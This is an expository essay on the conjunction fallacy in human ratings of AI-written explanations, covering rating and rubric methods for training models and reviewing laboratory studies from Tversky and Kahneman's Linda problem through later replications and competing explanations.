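# The conjunction fallacy in human ratings of AI explanations, and rubrics that guard against it

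## The conjunction rule and how people rate AI answers

The conjunction rule is the law of probability that "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. People commit the conjunction fallacy when they compare the two directly and judge "A and B" more probable. They typically make this error when B fits a description or completes a story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman documented the fallacy among students and physicians, most famously with a problem about a woman named Linda. Psychologists have argued about its cause ever since.

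The fallacy matters for AI because people grade explanations written by language models, and developers use those grades. A detailed explanation usually makes more claims than a brief one, and each added claim could be wrong. Raters who took detail as a sign of truth would therefore reward models for answers that are less likely to be entirely correct. But raters may like detail for other reasons, some of them good, so a preference for the more detailed answer is not necessarily an error.

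### Why an added claim cannot raise the probability

"A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone, because every possible state in which A and B both hold is also one in which A holds. Tversky and Kahneman note that this rule applies "regardless of whether A and B are independent" and that several rival formal theories of uncertain belief obey it too. The two probabilities are equal only when there is no chance of A without B.

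Putting a number on a longer statement takes the chain formula:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

No factor can exceed 1, so each further claim either leaves the product where it was or shrinks it.

Suppose a company's website goes down and an engineer asks an AI assistant for the cause. The short answer is "the database ran out of connections", meaning the site had used up the limited number of links it can hold open to its stored data. Given the evidence, that claim has probability 0.6. A detailed answer adds that Tuesday's software update caused the shortage, which has probability 0.5 if the first claim is true, and that the fault lay in the payment service, which has probability 0.6 if both earlier claims are true. The probability that every claim in the detailed answer is true, its whole-answer probability, is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18.

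Among 100 failures with the same evidence, about 60 would be database shortages. Tuesday's update would have caused 30 of those 60, and the payment service would be at fault in 18 of the 30. The short answer would be right in all 60 cases, and the detailed answer in only 18 of them.

The claims in this example depend on one another, since an update cannot cause a shortage that never happened. In many explanations, later claims depend on earlier ones in this way, so the formula uses conditional probabilities. Multiplying the stand-alone probability of each claim would count the doubt about the database more than once.

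A reader can catch a violation of the conjunction rule without knowing why the website failed. Tversky and Kahneman note that probability theory seldom determines the correct probability of a single event, because people with different knowledge may reasonably assign different probabilities. But it does limit how one person's probabilities can relate to each other. One engineer may put the database claim at 0.9 and another at 0.3, and both may be reasonable, but neither can consistently rate the detailed answer as more probable than the short one.

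The chain formula is also stricter than the conjunction rule. An engineer who accepts the three figures above but rates the whole detailed answer at 0.4 obeys the conjunction rule, since 0.4 is below 0.6. However, that rating is more than double the correct value. Tversky and Kahneman report that earlier studies had found that people generally overestimate conjunctions in this way. A rater can therefore greatly overrate a detailed answer without committing the conjunction fallacy, so counting fallacies will miss some of the overrating.

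### How raters grade answers

A rater is a person, paid or volunteer, who grades AI outputs. In the simplest format, the rater scores a single answer. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models from human judgements, gives a typical five-point scale that runs from "incorrect or unhelpful" to "correct, clear, and notably helpful". Many chat products use a cruder version, with only a thumbs up or thumbs down.

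More often the rater sees two answers to the same request and chooses between them. The choice may be a simple preference or a position on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with or without a tie in the middle. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question and receive answers from two anonymous models. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs", and its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, updated in November 2026, asks which one they prefer. Professional comparisons are much slower. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on real work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work and gave written reasons. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

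The remaining format is the rubric, a written set of questions, criteria and scales that the rater uses to grade an output. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote roughly 15 to 60 criteria for each task, then marked every answer Yes or No on each one. One criterion for a finance task was "States that vaccines are one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments". Other specialists marked a portion of the answers again, and agreement was very high (0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

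High agreement on small questions does not guarantee a good overall verdict. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to grade AI-written legal work both by scoring it against rubrics and by choosing between pairs, collecting 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices. The researchers had prompted one model to write each piece at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. The average rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for the choices, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.150 for the rubric scores, which took more than twice as long. Measured one judgement at a time, the gap was narrower, at 0.669 for the choices and 0.542 for the rubric scores. The study covers 30 legal tasks and one set of rubrics, and the intended order reflected general quality rather than truth. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that breaking a judgement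 into criteria must improve it.

One of the two main purposes of ratings is to compare models. Arena pools its votes with the Bradley–Terry method, which statisticians first developed for experiments with paired comparisons, according to Arena's *FAQ*. The method gives each model a strength and sets the chance that model A beats model B at A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. Winning votes raises a model's rank, regardless of why people voted for it.

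The other purpose is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Even when raters indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, developers generally keep only which answer was preferred. Lambert adds that the preferred answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. A rater comparing two false explanations of the website failure would still pick one, and the model would be trained on that choice.

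Rubrics can feed training as well. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its scores on the separate criteria:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₖ × sₖ

Here each s is the score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Extra claims lower the probability of the whole answer in the chain formula, where probabilities multiply, but they can raise the reward here because scores on positively weighted criteria add. A rubric for the website failure that gave one point each for naming a cause, a trigger and the faulty component would award the detailed answer three points and the short answer one, whether or not the names were right. Some rubrics counter this with negative criteria, such as those Yang and colleagues used to deduct points for invented facts and irrelevant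 material.

### Three questions behind one rating

A rater who prefers the detailed explanation of the website failure might be answering any of three questions:

- Is all of this true? On the figures above the short answer wins, by 0.6 to 0.18.
- Would this explain the event if it were true? Here the detailed answer has the advantage. An empty pool of connections accounts for the failure, but a faulty update also accounts for the pool running dry that week and not the week before.
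- Is this useful to me? An engineer who reads the detailed answer knows which update to reverse and which team to call. That may be worth having even at 0.18, if checking is cheap.

A rater can commit the conjunction fallacy only when judging how likely it is that everything in an answer is true, because the conjunction rule applies only to probabilities. A rater who picks the detailed answer because it is more useful does not violate the rule, even if that rater would agree that the short answer is more likely to be right. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that for some questions the more detailed statement is the legitimate choice.

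Ordinary rating instructions do little to separate these questions. Lambert's five-point scale combines "correct" and "helpful" in one grade, so a 4 could mean a true answer of modest use or a very useful answer with a doubtful detail. Neither of Arena's two wordings mentions truth. The experts who compared work for Patwardhan and colleagues often weighed structure, style, format, appearance and relevance along with correctness. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that even the single word "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. They argue that checking whether raters repeat their own judgements will not reveal this difference, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent.

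With a Yes-or-No criterion of the kind Wang and colleagues collected, the rater checks whether an answer "states that" something is the case, not whether the claim is true. The specialist already judged its truth when writing the criterion. Raters therefore don't have to guess whether the claims on the list are true, but they leave the answer's other claims unexamined unless another criterion covers them.

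Asking explicitly about truth would help, but it might not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people can let their answer to one question influence their answer to a neighbouring one, even when they know the two questions differ. A rater who finds the story about Tuesday's update satisfying as an explanation may come to think it likely. If the rater then judges the detailed answer more probable than the short one, they have committed the conjunction fallacy, whatever led them to that judgment.

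### Direct tests, indirect tests and nested pairs

Psychologists test for the error directly or indirectly. In a direct test, the same person judges both the conjunction and its part. In an indirect test, one group judges the conjunction and another judges the part. Tversky and Kahneman divide direct tests into subtle ones, where both statements appear but nothing draws attention to their overlap, and transparent ones, where the format makes the overlap obvious. They use the term "conjunction fallacy" only for direct tests, because only those can show that an individual contradicted the rule.

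Scoring a single answer resembles an indirect test. A rater who sees only the detailed explanation has no prompt to ask how likely its first claim would be on its own. Suppose one group of raters gives the detailed explanation an average probability of 0.5 and a second group gives the short one 0.4. The averages break the conjunction rule, although no individual rater has broken it. If the researchers assigned raters to the groups at random, they can largely rule out the possibility that one group happened to know more about databases, and conclude that the extra detail raised the judged probability. Tversky and Kahneman thought this arrangement might give a more realistic picture of everyday reasoning, because people rarely see a statement next to its own parts in daily life.

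Choosing between two answers resembles a direct test of the conjunction rule only if the question is about probability and the answers are nested, meaning that one contains every claim in the other and adds at least one. The two explanations of the website failure are nested, but most pairs that raters see are not. On Arena, two different models respond to the same prompt, and one response need not contain all the other's claims. The responses may give competing causes, or the same cause with different remedies.

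Without nesting, the longer answer can easily be more probable. Suppose the rival to the detailed explanation were the single claim that the site's security certificate had expired, and that claim had a probability of 0.05 given the evidence. The detailed explanation makes three claims, but at 0.18 it would still be more than three times as likely to be true, and a rater who preferred it would be right even on the strictest reading of the question.

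Length is a poor guide to risk for other reasons too. An answer may be longer because it repeats what the engineer already knows, such as the time of the failure, which lowers its probability by almost nothing. It may include a hedge, and "Tuesday's update may have played a part" is a much safer claim than "Tuesday's update caused it". Or it may offer alternatives, and "the database ran out of connections or the certificate expired" is longer than either half and at least as probable as either half. Researchers therefore can't tell how often raters commit the conjunction fallacy just from knowing that they usually pick the longer of two answers. They have to construct nested pairs and ask raters which answer is more likely to be true.

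## Laboratory experiments on judged probability

Tversky and Kahneman built their nested pairs from short descriptions of people and situations. Typically they chose a claim that seemed unlikely given the description and added a second claim that fit the description or supplied a cause for the first. They asked people to judge the unlikely claim both alone and combined with the second. They tested dozens of problems on more than 3,000 people.

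### Linda

In the best-known description, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her present life from most to least probable. Three of the statements were that she is a bank teller, that she is an active feminist, and that she is both. The other five were fillers, such as that she teaches in an elementary school, and they made the overlap less obvious.

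Tversky and Kahneman gave this task to three groups with different amounts of statistical training. The following shares ranked "bank teller and active feminist" above "bank teller":

- 89% of undergraduates who had never studied statistics
- 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken at least one statistics course
- 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics

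A second description gave similar results. In it, Bill is intelligent but unimaginative and rather lifeless, and he was good at mathematics in school. In the same three groups, 92%, 86% and 83% judged "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz for a hobby" more probable than "Bill plays jazz for a hobby."

The researchers had expected people to notice that the same claim appeared twice, once alone and once in combination, and to correct themselves. To test this, they also ran an indirect version, in which each list contained either the combination or its separate parts. Seeing both made no difference to how people ranked them. Among the undergraduates, the average rank was 3.3 for "bank teller and active feminist" and 4.4 for "bank teller" in both versions, where 1 is the most probable.

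Another 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each class. The average rankings by resemblance and by probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging probability by representativeness, which is how well an outcome fits one's picture of the person, thing or process behind it. Other psychologists dispute that account, but the description of Linda clearly affects how people rank the statements. When the researchers removed it and introduced her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination below both of its parts.

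Ranking eight statements takes some effort, so participants might have failed to compare the two that mattered. The researchers therefore showed 142 other undergraduates only those two statements and asked which was more probable. Of these students, 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

Participants could have produced that result without violating the conjunction rule if they read "bank teller," next to a statement about a feminist bank teller, as meaning a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 119 students to rate each statement separately on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 9 (extremely likely), on the theory that ratings would give people no reason to treat the statements as competing alternatives. The average was 3.5 for "bank teller" and 5.6 for the combination, and 82% of the students rated the combination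 higher. The indirect version is perhaps better evidence, since its participants never saw the two statements together and still ranked the combination higher.

### Physicians, forecasters and a suspect

Physicians also made this error when judging medical cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 practising internists short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in her lung after a gallbladder operation. Shortness of breath is typical in this condition, while partial paralysis is very unusual. The list included partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis together with shortness of breath. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the physicians ranked the pair of symptoms as more probable than the unusual symptom alone, and at least 73% did so in each case.

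The researchers stated in the instructions that a patient with "partial paralysis" could also have other symptoms. Of 62 physicians whom they asked, 60 confirmed that they had understood each symptom as possibly one of several. When the researchers discussed the same questionnaire with another 24 physicians and pointed out their errors, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

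In the medical cases and in Linda's, the added claim fits the description. In other problems, it supplies a cause or a motive. These problems are closer to explanations such as the one that the website failed because of Tuesday's update. In one of them, students ranked several possible findings of a police investigation into Mr. P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. For 86 students, one of the findings was that Mr. P. killed one of his employees. For another 85, that finding was replaced with one that he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police.

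The version with the motive excludes killings for revenge, self-defence or any other reason, yet students ranked it as more likely on average (2.90 against 3.17, where a lower rank means more likely). Half of the students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of those who saw no motive. In similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive tended to raise the judged probability of an act when the motive explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely and was not obvious beforehand.

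Professional forecasters showed the same pattern. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, the researchers asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. These are geometric means, which keep a few very large estimates from dominating the average. In a similar comparison, students gave a probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that causes such a flood.

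The problems about Mr. P. and the forecasts were indirect tests, and they do not show which group was further from the truth. Forecasters gave the detailed scenario a higher probability, but those who saw only the suspension may have overlooked one way it could come about and guessed too low, while those who also read about the invasion may have found the story persuasive and guessed too high.

Tversky and Kahneman tested how much a causal link between two claims contributes to the fallacy. They told 115 students that a health survey had picked a Mr. F. at random from the adult men of British Columbia, then asked whether it was more probable that Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58% of the students. For another 90 students, the age described an unrelated man, so the longer option was "Mr. F. has had a heart attack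 and Mr. G. is over 55". The error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks therefore accounted for about half of the errors, but many students still made the error without it.

### Checks for misunderstanding

Participants may have understood "and" or "probable" differently from the researchers. Tversky and Kahneman tested the first possibility with a question about the tennis player Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title. They asked 93 people to suppose that Borg reached the 1981 final and to rank four outcomes by likelihood. Of the 93, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set.

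The researchers then showed 56 other students possible set-by-set results and asked which outcomes each result was consistent with. Nearly all the students applied the ordinary logical meanings. They counted a result as "lose the first set but win the match" only when both parts were true, and as "lose the first set" whether Borg went on to win or lose. The check is not conclusive because these students were not the ones who made the error, but it gives no sign that the wording confused anyone.

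A bet on dice removed both words. The researchers described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which they would roll 20 times. Participants picked a sequence of colours and won $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. The two sequences that mattered were:

- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The longer sequence is the shorter one with an extra green at the front. Whenever the longer sequence appears, the shorter one does too, so any rolls that win with the longer sequence also win with the shorter. From any given starting roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of (1/3)⁴ × (2/3), or about 0.8%. The extra green multiplies that by 2/3, which gives about 0.5%. But the die is mostly green, and the longer sequence looks more like the die because a larger share of its rolls are green.

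Of the 260 students who chose a sequence, 125 played for real money. Of these, 65% chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of those who only imagined playing. The choice didn't depend on the word "probability" or the word "and", so it is hard to attribute the fallacy wholly to either word. The result also shows that a real prize does not necessarily reduce the error. In informal interviews afterwards, few participants seemed to have noticed that one sequence contained the other.

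### What helped with Linda

Tversky and Kahneman could not eliminate the error by simplifying the problem, so they tried to help people see it. They showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One explained that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but some bank tellers are not feminists. The other said that Linda resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was more convincing to 65% of the students. In the corresponding exercise for the dice, 76% of 88 students accepted the correct argument. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a game of chance with a payoff encourages people to think about what has to happen for each bet to win.

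Framing the question as a bet also reduced the error in the Linda problem. When the researchers asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the combination, compared with 85% when the question was which statement was more probable. The bet was hypothetical, so the drop must come from thinking in terms of winning and losing.

They also spelled out the overlap by adding the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement. Of 75 students, 57% still rated the combination higher on the nine-point scale, compared with 82% under the original wording. Only 16% rated it lower, and the rest rated the two equally, which the conjunction rule permits. When separate groups rated each statement, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the version with the added words averaged 3.9, and the combination averaged 4.5. The first two statements mean the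 same thing, but mentioning feminism seems to have made the bank teller more believable. The added words may therefore have reduced errors partly by raising the rating of the shorter statement.

Statistical training had the largest effect of anything the researchers tried on the Linda problem, but it made almost no difference when the two statements were scattered through a list of eight. The effect appeared in the rating-scale version, where the comparison was easy to see. The researchers gave this version to 64 social science graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford who had all taken several statistics courses. Their average ratings were in the right order, 3.8 for "bank teller" and 3.5 for the combination, and 36% committed the fallacy. These students differed from the undergraduates in more than their coursework, so the courses may not explain the whole effect.

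Interviews gave some idea of why. Students with and without training generally noticed that one statement contained the other, but the untrained students did not see why that should determine which was more probable. One of them accepted the conjunction rule as valid and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

### Rewards and discussion

Most of these participants worked alone, and many had nothing to gain from a correct answer. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) thought this made the error look more important than it is, because people usually discuss important decisions with others and have something to gain or lose. They gave the two-statement Linda problem to 361 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who worked alone, in pairs or in threes. Students in pairs or threes could discuss the problem,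 but each marked an answer separately. Some students received $2 for filling in the form. The others were told that there was a correct answer and that choosing it would earn them $4.

The share of students who chose the combination was as follows:

| | $2 for taking part | $4 for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58.1% | 33.0% |
| In pairs | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| In threes | 25.6% | 10.4% |

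Even the students who worked alone for a flat fee made the error much less often than participants in the original experiment, whose error rate was 85%. Small details of the description also matter. When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single", the error rate for students working alone for a flat fee was 35.8%.

Some of the improvement in groups would occur even if discussion only spread an answer that one member already had. Suppose each student independently has a 58.1% chance of getting the problem wrong, and anyone who sees the right answer always convinces the others. A pair would then fail only if both members missed it, with probability 0.581 × 0.581, or 33.8%, and a group of three would fail 19.6% of the time. The actual error rates were higher, at 48.2% for pairs and 25.6% for groups of three, so some students who saw the answer did not persuade their partners.

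The effect of the $4 is harder to interpret because the students who could earn it also learned that there was a correct answer. That information alone might have helped anyone who thought the question was a matter of opinion. Payment also usually helps less than it did here. Across experiments on the subject, about 55% of people answered correctly when paid for accuracy and 45% when not.

Charness and colleagues conclude that the fallacy is "of no serious concern for economics". Their results show that a clear question, an incentive to answer correctly and discussion with one or two other people can remove most of the errors. But the participants saw the two nested statements side by side and answered a question with one provably correct answer. Someone judging a single detailed forecast or diagnosis has neither advantage. Discussion can also spread the right answer only if someone in the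 group thinks of it.

Slowing people down may also help with some problems. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) had adults think aloud in an experiment with 76 participants. Thinking aloud reduced conjunction fallacies in judgments about people's characteristics but not in a game with poker chips. In the game, a single player must draw a blue chip from a bag, while both members of a two-person team must draw one. If the single player and one team member each have two blue chips out of ten, and the other team member has eight out of ten, the player's chance is 0.2 and the team's is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Marshall and Meins report that in an earlier experiment with these odds, 29% of adults thought the team would win. People made fewer errors with chips than with descriptions like Linda's.

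### Estimating both parts and counting people

The most successful remedies were tested on the health survey problem. Tversky and Kahneman asked students without statistical training what percentage of the men surveyed in British Columbia had had one or more heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one or more heart attacks. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question.

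They then varied the questions with new groups of students:

| What changed | Students | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 147 | 65% |
| Students also estimated the percentage over 55 before estimating the combination | 159 | 31% |
| Students estimated how many of 100 men, rather than a percentage | 117 | 25% |
| Both changes | 360 | 11% |

Neither change involves explaining the conjunction rule. Estimating the share of men over 55 makes people consider each group before the overlap. Counting encourages people to picture individual men. If 20 of the 100 men have had heart attacks, those who are also over 55 must be among those 20, so there cannot be 30 of them.

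The researchers also checked whether the students had misread the second question as asking how common heart attacks are among men over 55, which could reasonably produce a higher number. They asked 55 other students that question, and the average answer was 59%. The students who had made the error in the original problem had given an average of 45% for the combination, so they had not simply answered the other question, although it may have raised their estimates.

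Counting also helps with Linda-like problems when one person estimates both the whole and the part. Marshall and Meins cite a 1988 experiment in which 22% of participants committed the fallacy when they estimated how many of 100 people fitted each statement. Psychologists disagree about why counting helps. *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?* (2008) points out that earlier experiments had often both asked for counts instead of probabilities and introduced a definite group of people to count. When the two changes were separated, counts helped only if the question included such a group, and questions about probability could reduce errors as well. By this account, errors fall because people have a group in mind, not because they use whole numbers. The health survey does not fit this account perfectly. Its percentage questions already referred to the men surveyed, yet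 switching to counts still cut errors from 65% to 25%.

### A joint experiment by opponents

Counting might reduce the fallacy because it makes the overlap easy to see. If so, it should do little for people who see only one of the two statements. Kahneman and Tversky reported this pattern in 1996. Most people who estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" obeyed the conjunction rule. When different people made the two estimates, the average was higher for the combination than for bank tellers alone.

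The psychologist Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" is ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites everyone who belongs to either group. A participant who read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way would be right to give a larger number than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig tested this by asking students in Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. One group estimated that 132 were bank tellers, another that 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", and a third that 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students given the ambiguous phrase, 30% spontaneously asked what it meant.

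Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to test their disagreement in joint experiments, with Barbara Mellers collecting the data as a neutral party. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the results. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description, and different groups saw different descriptions. The main comparison was between "bank tellers and feminists" and the slightly awkward "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected the second wording to remove the ambiguity and therefore the inflated estimates. Kahneman agreed that it was clearer but predicted that the estimates would stay high. Participants also judged James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, for whom the likely category was "artists" and the unlikely one "Republicans".

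In the first of the three experiments, participants also estimated how many people belonged to one unrelated category, such as high school teachers. The second experiment had no unrelated categories. The third had five, and participants ranked all the categories before giving their estimates.

Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They registered their plans in advance and included no unrelated categories. The average estimates out of 100 in all four experiments were:

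| Experiment | Unrelated categories | Unlikely category alone | "and" | "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linda** | | | | |
| Mellers and colleagues, first | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, second | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| **James** | | | | |
| Mellers and colleagues, first | 1 | 28.9 | 33.1 | 32.0 |
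| Mellers and colleagues, second | 0 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 20.0 |
| Mellers and colleagues, third | 5 | 12.7 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 0 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

In 2001, neither side's prediction held throughout, and none of the three researchers had foreseen the pattern. With unrelated categories on the page, the clearer wording made no difference, as Kahneman had predicted. Without them, it lowered the Linda estimate for feminist bank tellers to 21.8, almost the same as the 21.4 for bank tellers alone, as Hertwig had predicted. Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that unrelated categories lead people to compare, which makes inflated estimates more likely. Hertwig also noted that adding the five unrelated categories had mainly lowered the estimates for bank tellers, while those for "bank tellers and are feminists" hardly moved. An experimenter can therefore make the effect appear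 or disappear by choosing what else to ask about.

The replication undermines Hertwig's explanation for Linda. When the page listed no unrelated categories, both wordings produced estimates nearly twice the estimate for bank tellers alone, and the clearer wording did not lower them. The replication also had about 250 people in each group, compared with about 96 in the second experiment by Mellers and colleagues.

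For James, however, Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect with either wording. They suggest that his description matches its likely category less well than Linda's does. Participants estimated that 36 of 100 people like James would be artists, and that 58 of 100 people like Linda would be feminists. They also thought James was more likely to be a Republican than Linda was to be a bank teller, so adding the likely category had less room to raise their estimate. Earlier research had linked the error to a large gap between the judged probabilities of the likely and unlikely categories.

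Counting works well against the conjunction fallacy when people estimate both the whole and the part, but it is unreliable when they see only one of them.

### How common the error is elsewhere

Error rates in these experiments range from about 10% to over 90%, depending on the problem, the wording and the people. These rates don't measure how often people make the error in ordinary life. Tversky and Kahneman say they constructed their problems to elicit it, and they compare their method to the study of optical illusions, which can reveal how vision works without showing how often people misjudge what they see. Their experiments show that under the right conditions many people, including experts, will rate a combination as more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman add that people may overestimate representative outcomes considerably more often than they commit the fallacy,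 since smaller overestimates do not break the conjunction rule.

Choosing statements at random avoids hand-picked problems. Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) did this with 213 adults from Uppsala, Sweden, in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*. They drew 100 statements at random from a database of facts about countries, such as "France has a larger area than Costa Rica", and randomly joined them into 50 pairs. Participants judged each statement and each pair true or false and rated their confidence. On average, a participant's answers implied that the combination was more probable than at least one of its parts in half of the pairs. An earlier study with the same design had found a rate of 47% among students. People who were better with numbers made slightly fewer errors, but the rate was high at every level of ability.

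The 50% is not directly comparable with the 85% for Linda. Participants gave 150 separate answers, and any excess, however small, counted as an error, so some of the errors may reflect ordinary inconsistency from one answer to the next. The study also cannot show what happens when someone adds a cause to an explanation, because facts about the sizes of countries don't explain one another the way a faulty update explains a website failure. It does show that the error doesn't require a carefully written story. Winman and colleagues point out that their pairs gave people no stereotype to match, so representativeness cannot be the only cause.

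## Competing accounts of why people make the error

An account of the conjunction fallacy has to explain both the Linda problem, where the error rate was 85%, and the randomly joined facts about countries, where people's answers broke the rule in about half of the pairs. Psychologists have proposed at least six accounts. Each gives a different reason why an extra claim might make a statement seem more likely, so they differ on which details would mislead a rater and what might prevent the error.

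### Fit with a picture or a cause

Tversky and Kahneman trace the error to judgments that people make without trying. When people read about a person, they notice how well she matches a stereotype, and when they read about an event and a possible cause, they notice how readily the cause would lead to the event. Probability is harder to judge, so these easier judgments influence people's answers when they are asked for a probability. People may rely on the easier judgments deliberately, be influenced by them unintentionally, or fail to notice that they are answering a different question.

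An added claim can make a description fit a person better while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman compare Linda's feminism to eyebrows in a simple drawing of a face, which make the drawing more like another face that has eyebrows. They also showed that the more representative group can be the less common one. Of 105 Stanford students, 68% said it was more representative for a female Stanford student to weigh between 124 and 125 pounds than to weigh more than 135. But when they asked 102 other students which group had more women in it, 78% chose the group over 135 pounds.

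The best evidence for causal fit is the comparison between Mr. F. and Mr. G., where giving the age to an unrelated man cut errors from 58% to 29%. Both men were chosen at random from the same list, so the change removed the link between the two claims but left each exactly as probable as before. Anyone who considered only how likely each claim was would have answered both versions the same way. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely a heart attack is in a man over 55, and that this higher probability raises their estimate that a man is over 55 and has had a heart attack.

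A bad fit between two claims has the opposite effect, making the combination seem less likely. People thought it likely that Bill, the lifeless accountant, was bored by music, but they ranked "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" below both of its parts.

The strongest evidence against representativeness comes from a 1991 study by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen, described in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016). It included questions about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets. Nobody has a picture of a typical alien from a planet they know nothing about, but when the separate claims were equally probable, people made the error as often as in problems like Linda's. The error was also as common for statements that combined claims about two different people, such as one pairing Linda's feminism with Bill's jazz playing.

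The mixed statements are only weak evidence against the representativeness account, because feminism still fits Linda and a reader could be responding to that fit. The questions about aliens are stronger evidence against it because, like the facts about countries, they give people nothing to match.

Critics have also complained that "representativeness" is too vague to predict when the error will occur. In reply, Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed an exact measure in 2001, which compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. This definition makes representativeness very close to the inductive confirmation account.

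If fit is the cause, raters will overrate details that match their idea of how websites fail, especially when a detail supplies a cause they had not thought of. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Adding the invasion of Poland to a forecast about diplomatic relations made a much larger difference. The researchers speculate that a large drop in consumption already brings rising prices to mind. Similarly, an engineer who already suspected Tuesday's update should be less swayed by an answer that blames it.

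### Ordinary meanings of "probable" and "and"

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many participants reasonably take "probable" to mean "believable" in the Linda question. Under that reading, ranking the feminist bank teller first breaks no law of probability. Listeners normally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. If the question were about mathematical probability, participants could answer it from the wording of the statements alone, and the description of Linda would be irrelevant. They therefore look for a meaning of "probable" that makes the description relevant.

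Hertwig and Gigerenzer studied what people thought "probability" meant by giving 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then asking them to explain the word to an imaginary person who didn't know it. Fifteen of the 18 had made the error. Only seven of the students' 39 explanations (18%) were mathematical, such as "frequency". The most common were "possibility" and some kind of correspondence between Linda and her activities. Twelve of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical explanation at all.

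If people interpret "probable" in whatever way gives Linda's description a purpose, they should be freer to read the word mathematically after using the description for another task. The researchers tested this with 90 students in Salzburg, some of whom first rated how typical Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. Doing these ratings first cut the error rate from 88% to 59%. Among students who thought aloud, the rate fell from 82% to 27%, and the researchers could not explain why the effect was so much larger in this group.

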